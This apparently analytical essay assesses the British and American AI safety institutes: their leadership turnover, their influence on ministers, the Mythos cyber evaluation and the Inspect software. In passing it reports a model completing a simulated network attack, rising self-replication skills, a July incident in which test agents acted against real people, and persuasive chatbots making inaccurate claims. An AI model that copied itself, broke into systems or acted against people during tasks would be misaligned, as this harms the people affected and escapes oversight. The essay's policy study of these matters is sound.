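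Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. Sizov relays a *Washington Post* report that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, then became acting director on top of his existing job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to the White House.

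The British institute has a budget several times larger than the American centre's and steady political support, which has lasted through a change of governing party and then a change of prime minister. These are clearer differences than legal status, since neither body has a statute and a minister could close the British institute without asking Parliament. A statute might have given the American centre its own funding and made it harder to neglect, but it would not necessarily have stopped an administration from removing a director it distrusted.

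The US government can also draw on more than the budget suggests. NIST has decades of experience in measurement and had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems by 2019. In March 2025 Reich reported that most of the people hired under President Biden were still at the institute. Technical staff can stay through several changes of director, but a centre without a settled leader will find it harder to recruit more staff or to win arguments with other agencies.

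### Will the experts stay?

The British institute has also lost much of its founding leadership. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, left, and in May 2026 The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Beaumont was interim director. Irving, citing family reasons, announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit research group in California. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said that Leung was giving up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser because of personal circumstances. By November, when de Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they were the institute's new directors.

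None of these moves was the departure to a better-paid industry job that critics of public-sector hiring expect. Ilott took another government job, Leung stayed on part-time as vice-chair, and Irving chose a non-profit. But a few senior people's moves are weak evidence about the engineers and researchers below them, who may be the ones companies most want to hire.

Some turnover is normal, and the harm it does depends on the rate. As an illustration, if a fifth of 100 technical staff left each year, the institute would need to hire 20 people a year to stay the same size, and people would stay for five years on average. If everyone left after two years, the length of an initial exception to the hiring rules, it would need to hire 50 people a year, and half its staff would always be in their first year. The terms on which the institute can keep people therefore matter as much as the terms on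 which it can hire them.

People who move between industry and government may also have divided loyalties. Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind. An official who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. But refusing to hire people from industry would leave a government with few who know how frontier models are built. The dismissal of Burns suggests that it might also deter other qualified people, who will hesitate to accept an appointment if a past job at a particular company can end it within a week.

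Government hiring may also weaken universities and non-profits that work on AI safety. The institute says its staff come from industry, academia and non-profits but does not give the proportions, so the size of any drain is unknown. Irving was a safety researcher at a developer before the institute recruited him, and his departure will lead to a new non-profit. The institute also makes grants to outside researchers. But specialists are scarce. Wallich says that for each person working to prevent catastrophic AI risks, many more are working to make models more capable, so an institute adds most when it trains newcomers or attracts people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

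### Expertise in one office

An institute can employ many experts without the rest of government becoming better informed. In July 2026, for example, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. The delay may only reflect a busy summer in which the institute was dealing with its own security incident, but it suggests how quickly one small unit becomes a bottleneck. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, yet every department without its own experts has reason to ask for their time.

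Knowledge of AI is spreading slowly through the civil service. Wallich and a colleague at the institute developed a course on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 of over half a million civil servants. Staff who move to other government jobs may spread more of it. In August 2026 Ilott became head of a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports, and Leung is now its security adviser. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has also moved closer to the centre of government. His new role includes attending Cabinet, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent that September. Staff who leave can therefore strengthen the state, even when their departure weakens the institute, if they take their expertise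 to an office where people make decisions.

Critics can still object that knowledge without authority changes little. In *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, an early proposal, a British think tank suggested a national laboratory called Sentinel that would serve as the "brain" of a national and eventually an international AI regulator. The think tank expected that controlling AI effectively would remain a research problem, so research and regulation would have to be unusually close. Britain built something like the laboratory without the regulator. The usual defence of a body without powers is that it can move faster. This defence holds as long as companies cooperate and other parts of government are ready to act. It is weaker in the case *The Closing Window* describes, where a government learns that it ought to restrain a developer but finds it has no means of doing so.

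### How to tell whether capacity exists

Whether work continues after important people leave is a better test of technical capacity than headcount or budget, which measure what a government has put in and can grow while the state learns little. The early signs for the British institute are good, since it published its demanding Zero Energy tests in December 2026, after Leung had stepped back and Ilott had moved on. Figures on how long technical staff stay, where they go next and how long vacancies last would be stronger evidence. If the institute kept losing people faster than it could train them, it would lose their knowledge too.

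Another sign of technical capacity would be that officials in other parts of government, such as the health or defence ministries, could read an evaluation, notice what it had left out and ask for a better one. The state would then have an ability that did not depend on a single unit. It would still depend on the institute if those officials forwarded every question about AI there.

Records of who knew what, and when, would be stronger evidence. They could show whether the institute told ministers about dangerous new abilities weeks before the developers announced them. If ministers kept learning of these abilities from company announcements, they were not benefiting from the state's own capacity, however many scientists the government employed. The 17 days in September and October 2026 when the institute had no access to new American models provided a natural experiment. If its staff could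 still tell ministers what those models were likely to do, based on their knowledge of earlier ones, the state had some capacity of its own. Otherwise, the government had mostly been relying on the companies for its knowledge.

The same question applies to equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using AI models to the £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab that the British government announced in October 2026. Such gifts allow public research on a larger scale than the budget alone could fund. But a laboratory that could not work without them would depend on the companies' goodwill, much as voluntary testing does.

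## Does better understanding lead governments to better decisions?

Governments hear what their institutes find and sometimes act on it. But most of the actions that outsiders can trace to a finding have been small, such as sending a warning letter, and there is very little evidence on whether ministers make better decisions with an institute than they would without one.

Better understanding helps only if a finding reaches an official who can act on it, changes what that official believes, and leads to a better decision than the official would otherwise have made. An email can show that a finding arrived, but it is much harder to show that it changed the reader's mind. Judging whether the decision improved requires comparing it with what the official would have decided without the finding, which nobody can observe.

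### How officials use research

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss listed seven ways policymakers use research, three of which matter most here. In direct use, an official facing a decision finds a missing fact in a study and decides accordingly. Weiss thought this was rare. More often, research slowly changes which problems officials notice and how they describe them, which she called "enlightenment". Politicians also use research to argue for a choice they have already made. Weiss did not think this improper, provided they did not distort the findings and their opponents could read them too.

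Looking only for decisions that changed within weeks of a report will miss much of an institute's influence. But an institute with no influence can also claim that its influence is slow. One check is whether officials elsewhere have adopted its concerns. In the *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (July 2026), Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, defended the Bank's computer security and added that the Bank wanted stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before their wider release. A central banker would have been unlikely to raise the subject three years earlier.

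### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the closest example of governments using technical understanding directly, because officials had a text to finish and needed someone who could check it. The 16 companies that signed promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or release the model.

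Small differences in wording matter in such a text. The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after a developer has added safeguards. If officials had applied them to the model without safeguards, a company whose model could help someone build a weapon would have had to stop, however good its safeguards were. Under the agreed wording it may continue, so a great deal depends on whether the safeguards work. A generalist could easily overlook this distinction. Geoffrey Irving, who checked the technical details, gives no example in *Reflections on AISI* of a phrase he changed.

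By late 2025 at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The commitments probably led to some of these frameworks, but not all, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. The frameworks also describe what developers intend to do, and developers may act differently under commercial pressure. Irving's advice plainly reached the people drafting the text, but any effect on the safety of a model would be indirect, and nobody has traced it.

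### Mythos and the ministers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. The institute warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

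The findings reached ministers within days. On 15 April Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cited them in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026). The ministers asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic government-backed security certificate and sign up to a free NCSC warning service. The NCSC's head made a similar appeal in the Financial Times, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited the institute's evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services.

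The ministers acknowledged that experts recommend the same precautions against ordinary attacks. The finding had changed how urgently they spoke but not what they advised. Keeping the same advice may well have been right, because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and missing backups.

It is less clear how much of the reaction depended on the institute. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported the Bank's plans two days before the ministers wrote their letter. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reports that the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada had already held emergency sessions before British banks got their briefing. These authorities were probably responding to Anthropic's own announcement. The law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports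 that Bailey asked Anthropic itself to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the weaknesses Mythos had found. Irving writes that other governments took up the institute's results widely, but they would have heard about Mythos anyway. The institute's main contribution was independence, because Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful and British ministers could tell firms that the government had checked the company's claims.

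Financial authorities gave firms more detailed advice but no new duties. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that an industry group convened by the Bank declared the sector "prepared" on 22 April. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms to find and repair weaknesses faster, and warned that those that had neglected basic security would become more exposed. In the same statement, which the FCA published, they said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

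The government's policy on AI itself did not change that spring either. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords in January that the government took the institute's advice "very seriously" and believed that the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use", which means leaving most rules to the regulators of the industries that use AI. On 28 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Narayan used almost the same sentence when an MP asked about compulsory safety assessments for dangerous systems.

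### From April to November

The position began to shift in October, when the Cabinet Office said that the government would consider using a cyber security bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services against AI systems that escape human control. It would also examine how organisations could report near misses. Two pilot projects that used frontier models in the government's own defences had also helped staff find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. That is a concrete benefit, although it is unclear how far the institute's findings led to the pilots.

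On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham relied on a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he read out their caveat that they "remain highly uncertain" about whether AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

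This is the shortest documented path from the institute's opinion to a prime minister's decision, but the letter was not the only influence on him. Burnham had spoken to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind two days earlier. The week before, a cyber-attack that he said involved AI had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He also asked the institute to publish its letter on the afternoon of his announcement, so he presumably wanted it partly to persuade others, though it could also have informed his decision.

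The attack also makes the response to Mythos look less impressive. In April ministers urged companies to secure their computers. Seven months later, after the attack on the DWP, Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defences, and his government promised to consider whether its cyber bill should cover public services. Some departments had improved their security in the meantime, as the pilots show. But the April findings could have justified a review, and the government seems to have ordered one only because of the attack.

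### What gets lost on the way to a minister

A finding can also change as it passes from one official to another. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". The AI Security Institute had measured something narrower, the length of hacking task that a model could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. It calls this set of tests its "narrow cyber suite".

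The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time had also changed, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and another new model then beat that trend, but it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Doubling every 4.7 months means roughly sixfold growth in a year, while doubling every four months means eightfold growth. The ministers may have had a newer estimate. But a company director who read their letter could easily have concluded that AI in general was becoming eight times as capable every year, which the institute had not found.

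The ministers and Ofcom summarised the same evaluation differently. The ministers described Mythos as "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed, while Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Each description has some basis, because the institute found steady improvement on the puzzles and a large jump on the simulated network. An institute that wants to improve decisions therefore has to check how others summarise its work, as Irving checked the text at Seoul.

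### Reports that everyone can cite

The eight-month figure had appeared in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The report also covers tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, although the institute had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted. The odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Safeguards had also improved. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40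 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as another's, with the two models released six months apart, but the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

These figures give officials a baseline for recognising unusual results, but few help a minister make a specific decision. Without the institute's earlier measurements, Kendall and Jarvis could not have told businesses that progress had sped up. The report is less useful to a minister who wants to know which company to worry about, because the institute chose not to compare developers. The institute also warned readers not to treat the report's trends as a forecast.

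The *International AI Safety Report* serves many governments in a similar way. Thirty countries agreed at Bletchley to support it. Britain commissioned it and the institute hosted its secretariat, as DSIT, the science department, told the chair of a Commons committee. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced an interim version for the Seoul summit and a full one just before the Paris summit of February 2025. A second edition followed in 2026. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026*.

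That restraint makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to accept one account of the science, but it leaves them the hardest step, deciding what to do. Governments can accept the same facts and still want different things. Within weeks of the first full edition, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration that other governments endorsed in Paris.

### A warning from Washington

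The US Congress created a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts on matters such as supersonic aircraft. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Over two decades the office produced about 750 reports, which usually set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one.

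Some of the US Office of Technology Assessment's work informed legislation. In 1983 its analysts reviewed the evidence on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In other cases, Congress went ahead despite the office's analysis. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect space-based defence against nuclear missiles was too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office refused. Congress continued to fund the missile defence programme, though with less money than President Reagan requested.

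The OTA closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses the previous November on a promise to shrink government, and wanted to start with Congress's own spending. The office cost only about $22 million a year, but critics said its studies duplicated work available elsewhere and took too long, often well over a year. Some also suspected it of a liberal bias. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office had survived by being useful to both parties and siding with neither. That neutrality may also have left it with few members willing to fight for it. Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the law that created it, so a statute would protect an AI institute less than its supporters might hope.

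UK AISI works faster than the OTA did, and it produces its own data by testing models, whereas the OTA mostly compiled other people's data. But the OTA worked for legislators and published most of what it wrote. UK AISI works mainly for ministers, and Parliament is a lower priority, as the Business and Trade Committee found when it tried to arrange a meeting in the summer of 2026. This matters because MPs are best placed to ask why a minister has ignored a finding.

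### Do briefings change minds?

Experiments on real policymakers are scarce, and none of the best-known ones tests an AI institute's briefings to ministers. The closest concerns American state legislatures. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received expert information, some received a story, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more strongly. The study was large and carefully designed, but it measured only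 attention, so it does not show whether the emails changed legislators' opinions.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied something closer to decisions, though not on AI. He worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and chose at random which legislators would receive research on which pending bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 bills. His wider research suggests that information affects the positions lawmakers take, and that they also take cues from better-informed colleagues, so briefing a few people well may influence many more. But a state legislator with few staff and a minor bill to consider is probably easier to sway than a cabinet minister who has a department, a party line and lobbyists to deal with.

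Changing officials' beliefs about AI may not be enough to improve their decisions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares local officials' answers to the same survey questions in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT appeared and public concern grew. Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views about what AI would do, but differed more over what government should do about it. Many officials also felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. Better information could help them feel more prepared, but it would not settle the disagreement between the parties.

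An institute could collect better evidence at little cost. Officials could write down before a briefing what they expect the latest models to be able to do and what they would do in response, then do the same a month later. Over a few years, the institute would learn which briefings made officials' expectations more accurate and whether any briefing changed their plans.

### Could understanding make things worse?

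Some critics worry that vivid demonstrations may persuade people for the wrong reasons. *The As-If Machine* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, describes an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. In experiments with 1,007 and 894 members of the public, the stories made risks feel closer than an expert-written account did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation each time. The effect on policy attitudes, also compared with the expert account, varied far more. It was 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. Ministers may be harder to persuade than the public, but such a technique could work even if the risk were not real. Watching a model take over a simulated network may have a similar effect on a minister who never learns that the network was undefended. Weiss used the term "endarkenment"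 for the unguided spread of bad or outdated findings among officials.

Avoiding demonstrations would not solve the problem, because companies will still give their own. A government institute can at least report its failed attempts along with the successful ones, as UK AISI did with Mythos.

A deeper worry is that officials who understand how powerful AI is may decide to build more of it, sooner. The institute's founders gave grounds for this worry when they compared ChatGPT to Sputnik, which the United States answered with a space race. When DSIT announced the institute's new name in 2025, it linked a deep understanding of AI to the need for democracies "to maintain our leadership in AI". In a June 2026 Lords debate, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a minister answered a question about security by citing both the institute's early access to new models and £1.6 billion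 for Britain's own AI industry. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that people should take a developer's warning of danger seriously, but not use it as an excuse to escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

There is a real risk that governments will race to develop AI, but an institute probably adds little to it. Governments already hear about AI's economic and military promise from investors, generals and AI companies, so those inclined to race would do so without an institute. Governments have far fewer sources on how easily safeguards fail. The criticism that an institute encourages racing applies more to one that reports only on capabilities than to one that also tests safeguards and studies how to keep control of models.

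Officials may also understand a danger and choose not to act. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government thought this the wrong approach. Ministers may have understood the evidence but doubted that a British ban would bind American companies, or given more weight to economic growth. Ministers can use research to estimate how likely a harm is, but they still have to judge how much growth to give up to avoid it.

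Secrecy makes all these disputes harder to settle. The AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods and aims. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous. But secrecy also lets the institute's defenders claim successes that outsiders can't check, and makes it easier for ministers to ignore its advice without the public knowing. Publishing that advice might partly help, and the institute was able to publish its letter to Burnham, the prime minister, almost immediately. But if it published advice only when the prime minister found it useful, the public record would make the institute look more influential than it is.

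### Knowledge for a day that may not come

Joseph Bloom, who leads a research team at UK AISI, gives a reason to build up this knowledge even if governments do little with it now. He thinks governments may be less likely than not to develop a strong will to act on AI, but if they do, government would matter much more, and so would knowing which rules work. If political will stays low, in his view, the institute can still help by making it easier for developers to behave well and by exposing flaws in their safety arguments.

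Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance that strong political will appears, and that the institute's knowledge is worth ten times as much if it does. That scenario then accounts for about 70 per cent of the knowledge's expected value (2 of a total of 2.8). On this view, judging the institute only by what ministers have done so far leaves out the value its knowledge would have if strong political will appeared.

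The argument has limits, because it could be used to justify almost any unread research and because knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than knowledge in most fields. Political will may also come suddenly after a disaster, when ministers want a plan within days and have no time to learn about evaluation methods. The institute would then need workable rules already drafted and staff whom ministers trusted.

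Burnham's announcement is an early test of whether better understanding leads to better decisions. He has asked for international agreement on keeping AI under human control, and the institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If it has spent three years learning which safeguards work and how to check them, it should be able to propose standards that other governments can use.

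## Can research and tools for outsiders justify an institute?

An institute might also justify its cost by producing things that people outside government use, such as free testing software and published experiments. This benefit does not depend on ministers reading the work or developers handing over unreleased models. But universities, non-profits and companies produce such things too, so an institute deserves credit only for what they would not have produced without it.

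### Why the market may supply too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and its maker cannot easily exclude people who don't pay. Published test methods fit this description well. A company that develops one bears the whole cost, while its rivals get much of the benefit. Software is easier to sell or keep secret, but if every organisation builds its own, they all pay for the same work and their results are hard to compare.

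A developer can publish its methods, but outsiders may suspect that it chose ones that make its own models look good. Negative results also don't attract customers, even though a finding that some feared ability is weak can save other researchers months and stop officials worrying about the wrong thing.

Companies give some tools away, though probably fewer than would be worth having. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic gave a new non-profit Petri, software it had used to check its own models for deception.

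### Inspect

The UK institute's best-known contribution is Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. According to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025), J.J. Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical at the institute. The institute released it in May 2024. Allaire wrote in *Case Study* (2024) that it was meant to encourage collaboration on safety testing, particularly in the public sector.

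UK AISI's *Tasks* explains that a test in Inspect, called a task, combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of questions or assignments, usually with the right answers. VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a teaching guide, describes the solver as how the model answers and the scorer as how the tester grades the answer. A simple solver sends the model a question and collects the reply, while a more elaborate one runs an agent. The scorer may look for the right answer in the reply or have another model grade it.

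Suppose a researcher writes 200 questions about computer security and wants to know whether a model does better with a search tool. The researcher replaces the solver and keeps the questions and marking the same, so any difference in score beyond chance comes from the tool. Another laboratory can run the same task on a different model. It can also use the software with its own questions that are too dangerous to publish.

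Many organisations have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had spent a year developing its own system and had run tens of thousands of test items on it. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. UK AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has built its testing platform on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. More than 240 people had contributed to the code by June 2026, up from about 50 in the months after its release.

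A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), its maintainers favour tests that come from credible sources, are hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and involve carrying out a task rather than answering a question. Groups of volunteers write much of the code.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that Inspect saved 30 organisations two years of an engineer's time each, at £150,000 a year. The total saving would be £9 million, or about seven weeks of the institute's budget. That leaves out the benefit of better tests and comparable results, which may be larger. Inspect was probably a very good use of a small team's time, but it would be hard to justify the whole institute by Inspect alone.

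Non-profits have also taken over much of the upkeep. Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, now develops Inspect jointly with the institute, and Generality Labs, a London non-profit, says in *Inspect Evals* that it maintains the library. The state may have been more important in starting the project than in keeping it going.

### The Engineering Playbook

Serious testing needs infrastructure beyond a way to ask questions and mark answers. In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a free guide to the rest of its system, with code where it could release it. The system has five layers. Evaluate is the testing framework. Isolate contains a model while it runs untrusted code, with stricter containment for riskier work. Connect manages and records researchers' requests to the companies that supply the models, which also keeps costs under control. Run provides the researcher's machine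 and data, and Scale provides the computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

The institute published the Playbook because every team attempting serious evaluation was building this infrastructure from scratch, and few wrote down how they did it. A new institute in a small country could save a lot of time by copying it, but would also copy any mistakes. The July incident, in which the institute's test agents acted against real people, happened about five weeks after the Playbook came out. The institute has promised to keep the Playbook up to date, and the safety changes it made after that incident may be the most useful addition.

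### An experiment on political persuasion

Some of the institute's research is also meant for outsiders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes chatbots good at changing people's political views. It was published in *Science* in late 2025 by a team from the institute and several universities, including Oxford, the London School of Economics and MIT.

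The researchers ran three online experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. There were 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 individuals, because some people took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Most then talked to an AI model instructed to argue for that position, and everyone rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly varied the model, the issue and the style of argument, using 19 models and 707 positions. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between people who had the conversation and a control group who did not.

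A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word text written by the same model. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the main training. At that rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need roughly 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points from size alone (10^(3.5/1.59)).

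The team also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique Cambridge Analytica was notorious for, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

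The extra facts were often wrong. Raters judged 81 per cent of the models' claims accurate across all the conversations, but only 62 per cent when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, with about 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. The falsehoods did not seem to cause the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

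Model size was not decisive, and a small group with a modest budget can make a free model persuasive, so a government cannot concentrate only on the few companies that train the largest models. The finding on personal tailoring is close to the kind of negative result that the market undersupplies. Still, the participants were paid, and it is unclear how many voters would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot.

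Almost nothing in the study's design required a government body. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a commercial website, and used models that were open or on sale. The science department helped pay for the study, and the team used Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer run by the University of Bristol. Public money and equipment made the work easier, and the very large sample allowed the researchers to measure an effect as small as half a point. But a university with the same resources could have run the study.

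A Yale team with a philanthropic grant soon ran a similar study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, on 19,145 people. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The study also qualified one of the institute's main findings, because instructions to use facts made little difference on average and reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13.

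### Research that companies neglect

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, came to value this kind of independence only after he left industry. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he explained that he had moved into government to inform policy and help people coordinate. He assumed then that most of the technical safety research he cared about fitted better inside a company, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*.

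He argues that company safety teams naturally concentrate on the research they are best placed to do. Shared tastes and some groupthink narrow the choice further, until people see that part of the field as the important part. Nobody knows whether the companies' favoured strategies will work, so it is worth having other organisations try different ones.

Irving concedes that some work is easiest to do inside a developer. One example is reinforcement learning at full scale, in which a company trains its largest models by rewarding the behaviour it wants. Another is research that needs complete access to the internal workings of the most advanced models. An institute could try to negotiate such access, but it would then depend on the companies again.

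The argument supports independent research more clearly than government research. Irving makes this point when he writes that the institute's work is sometimes good because it is in government and sometimes because it is "an independent research org full of talented people". His move to a non-profit suggests that he thinks people can do much of the independent research elsewhere.

Grants can also widen the range of research. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes a Challenge Fund that offered academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. It also lists alignment problems that the institute wanted to fund work on. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. One problem is how to reward a model for good work that is too difficult for people to judge. Another is how to test an alignment method without relying on human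 markers. The institute hoped that breaking a large problem into smaller ones would make it easier for outsiders to contribute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against becoming a research funder because they worry about overstretching its technical staff, who would have to choose and supervise grants. But a funder without experts may back the wrong projects. It would be sensible for a body such as ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, to provide the money and run the competitions while the institute advises on which problems matter.

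### A British assurance industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute supported private assurance firms, which check and certify for others that an AI system meets stated requirements. They propose that the institute develop Inspect into the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms. It would also help government buyers specify the checks they need, especially for critical infrastructure, where they may want a British firm to do them. The UK Accreditation Service, which already vets testing bodies in other industries, could then certify the firms that qualified.

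Forecasts for the AI assurance market are large but uncertain. *Assuring Growth*, by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, cites a projection that the global market will reach $276 billion by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government department's estimate that the British market will be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, while Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reports a figure from the same department of £6.5 billion by 2035. Because the British forecasts differ so much, a policy that looks worthwhile only on the higher one is risky.

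The existing industry may also owe little of its success to the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an ecosystem of 12,500 jobs that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley summit. But the 524 firms the department counted include many kinds of business, and the department emphasises fairness, transparency and privacy when describing their work, whereas the institute concentrates on security and has ruled out a focus on bias. Even the firms closest to the institute may not stay British. In January 2026 the multinational Accenture bought Faculty, which had worked on projects with the institute, for about $1 billion.

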